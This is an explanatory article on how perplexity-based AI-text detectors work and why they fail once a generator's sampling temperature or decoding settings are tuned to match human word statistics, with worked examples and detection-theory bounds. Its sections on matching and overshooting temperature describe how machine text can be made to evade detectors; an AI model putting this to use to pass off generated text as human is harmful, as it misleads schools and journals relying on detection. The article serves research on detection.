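# Why perplexity stops detecting AI-written text once the generator matches human word statistics

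## Perplexity, word frequencies and how detectors use them

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a language model produced a piece of writing. Schools run detectors on essays, and journals and conferences run them on manuscripts. In 2026, a leading computer science conference ran a commercial detector on every paper in one track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) before review (Nakajima and Mizuno, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026).

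The two main kinds of detector are trained detectors and likelihood detectors. A trained detector is a classifier that has learned from many texts labelled human or machine. A likelihood detector needs no labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model, called the scoring model, and computes a score from the probabilities that model assigns to the words. The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is. Machine text has tended to be more predictable than human text. But anyone who controls the generator (the language model and settings that produce the text) can change it until that difference disappears, though the output may still differ from human writing in many other ways.

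### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be *blue*, *green* or *clear*, but not *refrigerator* or *this*.

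The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the scoring model gives it in its context. A near-certain token has a surprisal close to zero and a far-fetched one has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Take the sentence "The pond is very blue", count each word as one token, and suppose the scoring model gives these probabilities (invented, to keep the arithmetic easy):

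| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| pond | 1/1024 | 10 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| very | 1/32 | 5 |
| blue | 1/32 | 5 |

The surprisals add up to 25 bits, an average of 5, so the perplexity is 2⁵ = 32. (The base is 2 because bits use base-2 logarithms. Any other base gives the same perplexity if the logarithm and the exponential both use it.) On average, the model was as uncertain as if each word were one of 32 equally likely options. If *refrigerator* replaces *blue*, with a probability of about one in a million, or 20 bits, the average rises to 8 bits and the perplexity to 256.

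### Word-frequency statistics

Unlike perplexity, word-frequency statistics ignore word order and context and only count how often words occur. The best-known regularity in these counts is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Under this law, the frequency of the r-th most common word in a large body of text is roughly proportional to 1/rˢ, where s, the Zipf exponent, is close to 1 in English. With s = 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. A larger exponent means that a few common words make up more of the text.

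Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest measure is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

Shuffling a sentence shows how separate the two kinds of measurement are. "Blue very is pond the" has the same word counts as the original, so every word-frequency statistic stays where it was, while the perplexity shoots up. In ordinary editing, though, a change in one usually moves the other. The surprisal of a word w splits like this:

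−log p(w | context) = −log p(w) − log [ p(w | context) / p(w) ]

The term −log p(w) depends only on how rare the word is overall, and the bracketed ratio is how much the context raises the word's probability. Replacing common words with rare synonyms increases the rarity term and raises perplexity, unless the context makes the rare words expected, as a chemistry paper does for *titration*. A word that has already appeared is easier to predict the next time, so a text with low lexical diversity tends to have low perplexity.

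Word counts alone can carry a lot of information about a text's origin. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, pooled the words each version used, and measured the distance between every pair of frequency distributions. The more two versions' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one was at detecting text from the other (rank correlation −0.85).

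### The threshold test and how to grade it

A perplexity detector labels any text that scores below a chosen cut-off as machine-written. *AI vs. Human* (2023) describes one that measures perplexity with SciBERT, a language model for scientific text. Its F1 score, which combines how many machine-written texts it catches with how many of its flags are right, was 94% on scientific abstracts with a cut-off of 2.6 and 77% on encyclopedia-style descriptions with a cut-off of 4.6.

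Perplexity has no universal scale, so such cut-offs don't carry over from one setup to another. In *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023), many of the machine texts had perplexities near 25, while human texts were closer to 50. Tian, the founder of the detection company GPTZero, wrote in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to be human-written. In autumn 2023, GPTZero replaced perplexity and burstiness (the variation of perplexity across a document) with a trained model.

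Chat assistants' output tends to score low for several reasons. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, point out that developers train language models to minimise average surprisal. They also suspect that modern models resemble one another because they share similar components and much of their training data, which would explain why one model's output is unsurprising to another. Most systems then favour the more probable tokens when generating text, and instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model answer as an assistant, tends to concentrate probability on fewer phrasings. Human writers have something particular to say, and Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, argue that a model trained on many people's text reflects how people write collectively, which differs from how any individual writes.

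Any cut-off misses some machine texts and wrongly flags some human ones. To evaluate the score without choosing a single cut-off, researchers use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged as the cut-off changes. It equals the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. If two machine texts have perplexities of 10 and 20, and two human texts have 15 and 40, the machine text has the lower perplexity in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the score more often ranks the human text as more machine-like.

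AUROC summarises performance across every cut-off, including those that flag too many human texts for a school to defend. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is closer to how people use detectors. It is the share of machine texts a detector catches when the cut-off is set to flag 1% of human texts. The two measures can differ widely. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* that average log-probability, which is perplexity in another form, had an AUROC of 0.76 on one benchmark but caught only 15% of the machine texts, even at a looser 5% false positives.

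A low false positive rate matters most where machine text is rare. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 95 of them and 495 human essays, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. If half the essays were machine-written, 95% of its flags would be correct.

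### GLTR

An early tool built on these ideas came from Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*. They started from the observation that most systems sample from the head of the distribution, because text from the tail reads badly. GLTR runs three tests at each position in a text:

- the probability the scoring model gave to the word that actually appears;
- the rank of that word among all the words the model could have predicted;
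- the entropy of the prediction, meaning how spread out the probabilities were before the word appeared.

The display colours each word by its rank: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. Machine text is mostly green and yellow. Human text has more red and purple, even where the model's predictions were concentrated on a few words.

Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of three machine sources and three human ones. Average probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.71, with wide variation between sources. The spread of words over the four rank bands gave 0.87, and plain word counts gave 0.63. In a separate trial, 35 students told real from generated text with 54% accuracy without the colours and 72% with them.

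The GLTR paper acknowledges that its method assumes generators rarely sample from the tail of the distribution. It says a generator forced to do so could fool the tool's colour coding, though the text would lose coherence. It also notes that a 2008 study found the opposite relation between entropy and machine origin, and attributes the reversal to better language models. The direction of a likelihood signal had therefore already reversed once before 2019.

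### Correcting perplexity for the topic

Raw perplexity doesn't separate how predictable the writer is from how predictable the subject is. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words *capybara* and *astrophysicist* are predictable given that request, but a detector scores the text without the request. The scoring model gave the passage a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text, so a perplexity threshold would have classified it as human. Three widely used likelihood detectors correct for this by comparing a text's surprisal with a baseline computed for that same text.

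**DetectGPT.** Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model, T5, blanks out two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone and fills the gaps, and the procedure repeats this about a hundred times. The score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃) over the altered copies x̃

They then divide it by the spread of the copies' log-probabilities. Text sampled from a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less probable and d is large. Changes to human text can make it more or less probable, so d stays nearer zero. On news articles from five generators, with each generator scoring its own output, the average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for plain log-probability.

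**Fast-DetectGPT.** A hundred rewrites per passage are expensive. Bao and colleagues leave the passage alone and compare each token with other tokens the model might have put in the same place:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the model resamples every token given the original context. If the same model samples and scores, the numerator is the expected surprisal minus the observed surprisal. Human passages score near 0 and machine passages near 3. Averaged over five generators, the AUROC was 0.87 for likelihood alone and 0.50, or chance, for entropy alone. Combining them this way raised it to 0.99 and ran about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

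**Binoculars.** Hans and colleagues divide where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and they bring in a second, closely related model:

B(s) = log PPL_M₁(s) / log X-PPL_M₁,M₂(s)

The numerator is the average surprisal of the text s under model M₁. The denominator is the log of the cross-perplexity. At each position, this is the sum of every possible next token's surprisal under one model, weighted by the probability the other model gives that token. These sums are then averaged over all positions. The result is roughly how surprising a machine's own choices would be at those points in the text. A low ratio indicates machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901. In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

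All three corrections account for the topic, but they still assume that a machine picks more probable tokens than a person would in the same place, which holds less well for newer generators. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested unedited machine text on three recent benchmarks, with the direction of every score fixed in advance. The last row shows their own method, which scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token before it, and checks whether the earlier text helped more than expected under the model.

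| AUROC | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Context Perturbation Discrepancy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The GEN column hides opposite results for two of OpenAI's open-weight models. Log-probability had an AUROC of 0.03 on GPT-OSS-20B, meaning that the machine text was less predictable than the human text in 97 of 100 pairs. On the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.78, so the machine text was usually more predictable. Each set of texts can be separated from human writing, but no single perplexity threshold can catch both. The last row suggests that token probabilities still hold plenty of evidence when a detector doesn't rely on their overall level, though the method is new and was tested by its own developers.

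### Human texts that score as machine text

Detectors use predictability as a sign of machine writing, but people can write predictably too. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays, but on average they flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

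Liang and colleagues then changed the essays' word choice and showed that the detectors were responding to vocabulary. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their perplexity rose and the false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, even though the essays now contained AI edits. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their perplexity fell and the false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%.

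The extent of the bias is less clear. The essays came from a single Chinese forum, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, already an old model, for scoring. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of another set of learners' essays, whether or not their grammar had been corrected. Schnell compares the TOEFL result with work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. However, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. The size of the bias depends on the detector and the kind of essay. Schnell seems right that low perplexity is evidence of machine origin but can also have other causes.

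The European Patent Convention requires claims to be clear and concise, which pushes human drafters toward the same predictable prose that language models produce. Banerjee (2026), in *The Perplexity Trap*, tested detectors on 500 granted telecom patents and 500 machine-written counterparts. On the claims, Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 61.3% of the human texts, Binoculars 78.3% and DetectGPT 80.5%. The failure persisted when Banerjee replaced the small scoring models, chosen to fit a consumer graphics card, with the larger ones that the detectors' developers had used.

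A badly placed cut-off can also produce a high false positive rate. Tuning the cut-off to patents would lower that rate, but perplexity would still be a weak detector. A simple classifier using seven measures of linguistic complexity, and no token probabilities, reached 74% accuracy, 13 points better than perplexity alone at a comparable setting, though it still flagged 28% of human texts. Perplexity was therefore right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

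### Goodhart's law

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to fool the detector. What happens when somebody does is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control things. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. In its terms, a regulator cares about a goal but can only act on a metric. For a detector, the goal is to find machine-written text and the metric is low perplexity.

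*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when no one is trying to game the metric. If the metric equals the goal plus noise, selecting for extreme values of the metric also selects for noise. A detector that flags the most predictable essays will therefore flag those by cautious learners of English along with machine text. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

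*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a rule that worked on news and essays fails on patent claims, because people, too, write them at very low perplexity.

*Causal* Goodhart involves an intervention. In the subtype called metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly and leaves everything else as it was, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching anything. Liang and colleagues produced a clear example with 31 college admission essays that ChatGPT had written from scratch. A second prompt, asking for more literary language, raised the essays' perplexity and cut detection from as much as 100% to at most 13%, even though ChatGPT had still written all of them.

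*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Penalties based on a detector create such agents, because they give everyone who wants machine text to pass a reason to care about its perplexity. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The objection has some merit for detection, because the label doesn't specify how the agent evades the detector. An evader can manipulate the metric by changing the generator, or can select by producing many drafts and keeping those that score as human.

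How badly the detector then fails depends on how far the evader goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For a detector, the weak form is an AUROC of 0.5. The strong form is an AUROC well below 0.5, where the detector tends to rate human texts as more likely to be machine-written than machine texts. An evader can move from the weak form to the strong form by raising the generator's sampling temperature too far.

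## What matching one statistic changes and what it leaves

Average surprisal is a single number, while a generator assigns a probability to every possible text. Adjusting the generator until its average surprisal matches that of human text leaves most other differences in place and can create new ones. A vocabulary of three word types is enough to calculate how much evidence of AI authorship remains.

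### The best possible test

Suppose a developer knew exactly how probable any text x is under the generator, g(x), and under human writing, h(x). The best score would then be the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = g(x) / h(x)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the generator is 1,000 times as likely as a human writer to produce that exact text. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that no test catches more machine texts at the same false positive rate than one that flags the texts with the highest ratios. Flagging a text x adds h(x) to the false positive rate and g(x) to the share of machine texts caught, so flagging the texts with the highest g/h first catches the most machine texts for a given false positive rate. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies the lemma to detection and to working out whether a text was in a model's training data, and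 argues that the same ratio is the best test for both.

The logarithm of the ratio is log g(x) − log h(x). As Smirnov (2026) explains in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, a perplexity test substitutes the scoring model's probability for g(x) and drops the human term, h(x). A stock phrase in a formal essay is probable under a language model but also in human writing, so subtracting log h(x) should cancel much of log g(x). Without that subtraction, the phrase's high probability counts in full as evidence of AI writing.

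Smirnov measured the effect by scoring only human texts, some formal and some informal. Raw surprisal gave an AUROC of 0.68 and a score based on word ranks gave 0.91, so both tended to rate the formal writers as more machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT (0.33) and Binoculars (0.45) tended to rate the informal writers as more machine-like. Their baselines partly substitute for the missing human term, although they come from language models, not people.

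Perplexity alone would be the best test if people were equally likely to write every text of a given length, or if human writing were a flatter version of the generator's distribution, so that log h(x) rose and fell in step with log g(x). Neither is true, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) says that its perplexity test is justified mainly by working in practice. The paper also helps explain why such tests improve with length. Under certain conditions, the average surprisal of a long text sampled from a language model settles at a fixed value, called the entropy rate. If human text settles at a different value, longer texts are easier to tell apart. Once the two values are equal, extra length no longer helps a test that uses only the average.

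### Temperature as the smallest change

Someone who wants to raise a generator's average surprisal will usually want to change its output as little as possible otherwise. The standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(w) is the generator's original probability for each possible next token w, and q(w) is the new one, then:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) · log [ q(w) / p(w) ]

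It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q moves away from p. The problem is to find the q with the smallest divergence whose average surprisal, measured with the original p, equals a chosen value m. Two constraints apply (the probabilities sum to 1, and the average equals m), so the solution uses two Lagrange multipliers, ν and λ. Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives:

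log q(w) + 1 − log p(w) + λ · log p(w) − ν = 0

Apart from a constant, log q(w) is therefore (1 − λ) · log p(w). Writing 1/T for 1 − λ:

q(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is temperature, a setting most language model software offers. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower T makes likely tokens more likely, and a higher T flattens the distribution. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) presents a closely related theorem in which the entropy of q is fixed, and the answer is again temperature. That theorem assumes that a single token is most probable and that no token has zero probability. The paper also notes that the result is specific to this measure of closeness.

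A single temperature can match only a single average. To match k statistics s₁ … s_k, the smallest change has the form

q(w) ∝ p(w) · exp( θ₁s₁(w) + … + θ_k s_k(w) )

with one parameter θ for each statistic, as an appendix to *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) finds the same pattern in models that label images. A constraint on the whole dataset calls for one temperature, a constraint on each image calls for a temperature per image, and a constraint on each pixel calls for a temperature per pixel. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 99,999 probabilities that can vary independently in every context. Temperature moves all of them together along one curve.

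The appendix also shows that the rate at which any other feature f changes with θ is the covariance between f and the statistic being adjusted. Rare words have high surprisal, so raising the temperature makes them more frequent whether or not the generator was using too few. A feature uncorrelated with surprisal hardly changes at first, so any gap between machine and human text on that feature remains.

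All of this holds in one fixed context, but a real generator applies temperature at every token, and each choice changes the context for the next. The smallest change to the distribution over whole texts would raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T. That requires a sum over every possible text, so software adjusts one token at a time instead. Mattei and Loureiro use a two-token example to show that this can make text less varied at a higher temperature. The first token is close to a coin flip. The slightly likelier outcome leads to a second coin flip, and the other leads to a token that is 99% certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 sends more texts down the predictable path, so the entropy of the two-token text falls from about 1.55 to 1.52 bits.

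Token-by-token temperature also leaves a trace. Under temperature τ, a text's probability is P(x)^(1/τ) divided by ε(x), where P is the original model and ε(x) is the product of the sums in the temperature formula, one for each position. The log-likelihood ratio between tempered and ordinary sampling is then:

(1/τ − 1) · log P(x) − log ε(x)

In *TempTest*, Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025) built a detector from this expression by dividing it by the text's length and reversing its sign. They compared 300-token human passages with passages from Llama 3.1 at a temperature of 0.8. Log-likelihood alone separated the two groups poorly, but when they plotted it against log ε(x), a straight line could divide the groups.

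TempTest requires an estimate of both the model and the temperature, and its formula uses untempered machine text as a substitute for human text. Kempton and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why human writing resembles untempered text, though it did in their experiments. Their method covers temperatures up to 1, which make text more predictable, but a generator would often have to go above 1 to make its text less predictable.

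### A worked example with three word types

Suppose a language has three types of word (common, middling and rare), and each word in a text is independent of the others. One model is both the generator and the scoring model. It uses the three types with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while people use them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Word type | Surprisal in bits | Generator at T = 1 | Humans | Generator at T ≈ 1.78 |
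|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Middling | 2.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Rare | 3.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The average surprisal of the generator's text is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.16 bits per word. The same sum with the human frequencies as the weights gives 1.52 bits. Over 200 words, this gap is large enough for a perplexity test to reach an AUROC above 0.999.

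Raising the temperature to about 1.78 brings the generator's average surprisal up to the human average of 1.52 bits. The perplexity test then has an AUROC of about 0.5, and it would stay there if the texts were ten times as long. But the word frequencies still differ. A 200-word human text contains on average about 20 rare words and 80 middling ones, while the adjusted generator's text contains about 37 rare words and 54 middling ones. The generator uses too few middling words and too many rare ones, and these two errors cancel in the average surprisal.

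Before the adjustment, at T = 1, the generator used rare words exactly as often as people do, but it used common words too often and moderately common words too rarely. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of less likely words in a fixed pattern, so it couldn't correct the moderately common words without also making rare words too frequent.

For a 200-word text, the full likelihood ratio averages about 15 bits in favour of the correct origin, whether the text came from the adjusted generator or a human. A detector that flagged only texts with a ratio above 2¹⁵ would catch about half of the machine texts and wrongly flag fewer than one human text in 30,000. Across all cut-offs, the ratio has an AUROC of about 0.999. Counting the rare words gives 0.99, so a detector wouldn't need the exact ratio if it had some idea of which feature to measure.

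At T = 1, the likelihood ratio for machine text averaged 28 bits, and matching removed nearly half of that evidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that the temperature at which human and machine text have the same average surprisal is also the temperature at which the model gives human data its highest probability. By that measure, changing the temperature further in this example can't bring the generator any closer to human text. Getting closer would take a second parameter. With three word types, two parameters are enough to match the human frequencies exactly, and then no test could tell the texts apart. A real vocabulary needs many more parameters, and its probabilities change with every context.

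The remaining evidence accumulates with length, so 400 words would give about 30 bits. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) shows that, for independent tokens, the best test's error falls exponentially with length, at a rate set by the KL divergence between human and machine text. The paper also concludes that models with lower perplexity on human text are harder to detect. But a generator's own output can score at a human level even if the generator doesn't predict human text well.

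Real writing isn't a string of independent words, and the example's frequencies are invented. Smirnov ran a rough equivalent with real texts. A trained detector based on the model ELECTRA had an AUROC of 0.85 on text from unfamiliar generators. When Smirnov compared only human and machine texts with matching perplexity under an outside model, the AUROC barely fell, to 0.83. It fell to 0.58 when the texts were matched instead on the detector's own internal measure of how typical a text is. Matching one statistic can therefore defeat a detector that relies mostly on that statistic, but this detector did not rely mostly on perplexity. Smirnov matched the texts by selecting them, though, which is easier than changing a generator so that all its output matches.

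### Matching and overshooting

An evader who raises average surprisal past the human value has overshot. *DivScore* (2025) contains a derivation that makes the difference from matching easy to see. If the scores of human and machine texts both follow normal distributions, with means μ_h and μ_m and standard deviations σ_h and σ_m, the paper's integral for AUROC simplifies to

AUROC = Φ( (μ_h − μ_m) / √(σ_h² + σ_m²) )

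where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a lower score counts as more machine-like. When the means are equal, AUROC is 0.5. If the machine's mean is well above the human mean, the expression inside Φ is large and negative, and AUROC approaches 0.

A one-sided threshold flags only texts with low surprisal. A two-sided threshold flags texts whose surprisal is too far above or below the human average. In the table, the two-sided threshold is set to flag 5% of human texts.

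| Temperature | Average surprisal in bits | AUROC of perplexity | Caught by a two-sided threshold | Average evidence in the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | above 0.999 | over 99% | 28 bits |
| 1.78 | 1.52 | 0.50 | 8% | 15 bits |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 80% | 24 bits |

At a temperature of 3, nearly every machine text gets past the one-sided threshold, the best evasion rate in the table. But the two-sided threshold catches 80% of the same texts, because almost no human text is that unpredictable. At the matched temperature it catches 8%, slightly above its 5% false positive rate, because the machine texts vary a little more than the human ones. Evading a two-sided threshold therefore requires matching the human average rather than just exceeding it.

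Overshooting is easy to produce on real models. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, changed decoding settings and saw AUROC fall from 0.99 to as low as 0.01. A score with an AUROC of 0.01 separates the texts as well as one with 0.99, but in the opposite direction, so anyone who knew about the change could recover the detector by reversing the score.

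Detection can fail this way even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that a detector called Lastde++ had an AUROC of 0.99 on stories by Llama-2-13B but 0.31 on stories by GPT-5-chat. At its fixed cut-off, it caught essentially none of the GPT-5-chat stories (an F1 score of zero). The paper's own method, SurpMark, had an AUROC of 0.82 and an F1 score of 0.75 on the same stories.

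A detector's accuracy can be near chance even when its scores separate human and machine text in reverse. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that Binoculars had an accuracy of 50.3% but an AUROC of 0.217, where 0.5 is chance. The low AUROC could come from reading the score the wrong way round rather than from overshooting, since machine text had a lower average perplexity than human text under GPT-2 (30 against 40) in a sample of 200 texts from the same study. In either case, the score contained a usable signal.

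Whether a test should flag text for being too predictable or too unpredictable depends on the generator's settings. *DetectLLM* (2023) assumed that machine text has higher entropy than human text and got results worse than chance, though they improved as the temperature rose. It suggested assuming the opposite for text generated at low temperature. A two-sided threshold avoids having to choose, and a developer can set one using human texts alone. However, it puts writers whose prose is unusually hard to predict at risk of false accusations, as well as cautious writers with very predictable prose. To keep the same overall false positive rate, it also needs a more lenient cutoff at each end than a one-sided test would.

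### Limits on every detector

If matching one statistic leaves evidence behind, one could ask what happens as a generator matches more and more of them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, gave a general bound. It uses the total variation distance between machine and human text:

TV(g, h) = ½ · Σ | g(x) − h(x) |

The sum runs over all possible texts. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that g and h give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. Applying that limit at every cut-off and taking the area under the resulting curve gives:

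AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. The limit is 0.875 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.995 at 0.9.

The inequality holds however the detector works. Sadasivan and colleagues add an empirical premise, that the distance shrinks as language models improve, and conclude that even the best detector will do only slightly better than chance against a good enough model. The premise is plausible for a model trained only to imitate human text. It is less obvious for chat assistants, because developers also train them to give answers that people rate highly, which can move their writing away from the human distribution. Sadasivan and colleagues described their analysis as an "impossibility result" in the abstract of the 2023 version and as a "theoretical framework" in the abstract of the 2025 journal version, which seems a fairer description.

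Nobody can calculate the total variation distance for real writing, because nobody knows g and h for every text. A detector's failure doesn't show that the distance is small. When Sadasivan and colleagues ran GPT-2 output through a paraphrasing model, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598, which shows only that DetectGPT no longer worked well. A detector's success does set a minimum for the distance, and so does a detector that ranks texts almost entirely backwards. Dubois and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.01, which becomes 0.99 when the ranking is reversed. The bound then implies a distance of at least 0.86, so those texts were still very unlike human writing even though they evaded the detector.

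Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance for one text doesn't rule out detection when more text is available. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections rises towards 1 as n grows, for any starting distance δ above zero. Their formula for the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε is:

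n = Ω( (1/δ²) · log( 1/(1 − ε) ) )

The symbol Ω means that the formula gives the rate of growth and leaves out a constant. Halving the distance δ quadruples the number of texts required. The formula is best read as a worst case, because a generator that sometimes writes things no person would write can be detected with fewer texts. If δ is 0.1, one text allows an AUROC of at most 0.595, but by standard inequalities 600 independent texts are always enough for the likelihood ratio to exceed 0.97. In practice, AUROC can rise much faster. In one of the paper's experiments, using two passages instead of one raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

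The two results are consistent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, faults the original bound for ignoring the number and length of texts. But the bound applies to any unit of text, so a detector can treat a thousand posts as one long document and use the distance for that document. In the three-word example, the distance for a single word from the matched generator is 0.13, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.62. For 200 words, the distance is about 0.98.

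Chakraborty and colleagues also estimated that, on news and encyclopedia passages, the AUROC of the best possible detector rises from 0.58 when it examines single words to 0.97 when it examines six-word sequences. This is consistent with a generator coming close to human word frequencies while still combining words differently. However, the 0.97 estimate is probably too high. With only 500 passages from each source, most six-word sequences appear once, so even two samples of human writing would seem to have little in common.

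The theorem assumes independent texts, which is optimistic for texts by one person or on one subject. A second version allows sentences on the same topic to depend on one another, and it requires more samples as that dependence strengthens and as the number of sentences per topic grows. The theorem is still useful to an investigator examining a social media account with thousands of posts, but less so to a teacher with one essay, who cannot collect more samples and has to hope the essay is long enough.

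Both theorems describe the best possible detector, which uses the exact g and h. A real detector has to estimate them, and testing more text from the same writer doesn't correct a bad estimate. If the estimate of human writing differs from that writer's style by more than the generator does, every extra page can make the detector more confident in the wrong answer.

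## Decoding settings that bring text close to human word frequencies

Temperature is one of several settings that control how a model's probabilities become text. Others exclude unlikely words or discourage words the text has already used. Engineers introduced most of these settings to make machine text read better, but some also bring its word frequencies close to human values. Changing just one of them can make a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 fail, and it requires no special tools or retraining.

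### How decoding settings work

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns the one with the highest total probability. Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the model's unmodified probabilities.

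Pure sampling now and then produces a bizarre word, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together hold a noticeable share of the probability. Truncation rules prevent this by setting some tokens' probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. Four of them matter here:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
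- Locally typical sampling starts with the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the prediction (its average surprisal) and adds more until their probabilities reach a total of τ.
- Eta sampling keeps every token whose probability is above a floor, η = min(ε, √ε · e^(−H)), where H is the entropy in natural-log units. The floor drops when the model is very unsure what comes next.

Suppose the model gives the next word in the Walden Pond sentence these probabilities: *blue* 0.40, *clear* 0.25, *green* 0.15, *still* 0.10, *cold* 0.06, *glassy* 0.03 and *refrigerator* 0.01.

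| Rule | Words it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | blue, clear, green |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | blue, clear, green, still |
| Typical, τ = 0.3 | clear, green |
| Eta, ε = 0.05 | blue, clear, green, still, cold |

Typical sampling drops *blue*, the most probable word, because it is less surprising than the average word at that point. A τ closer to 1 would keep *blue* too.

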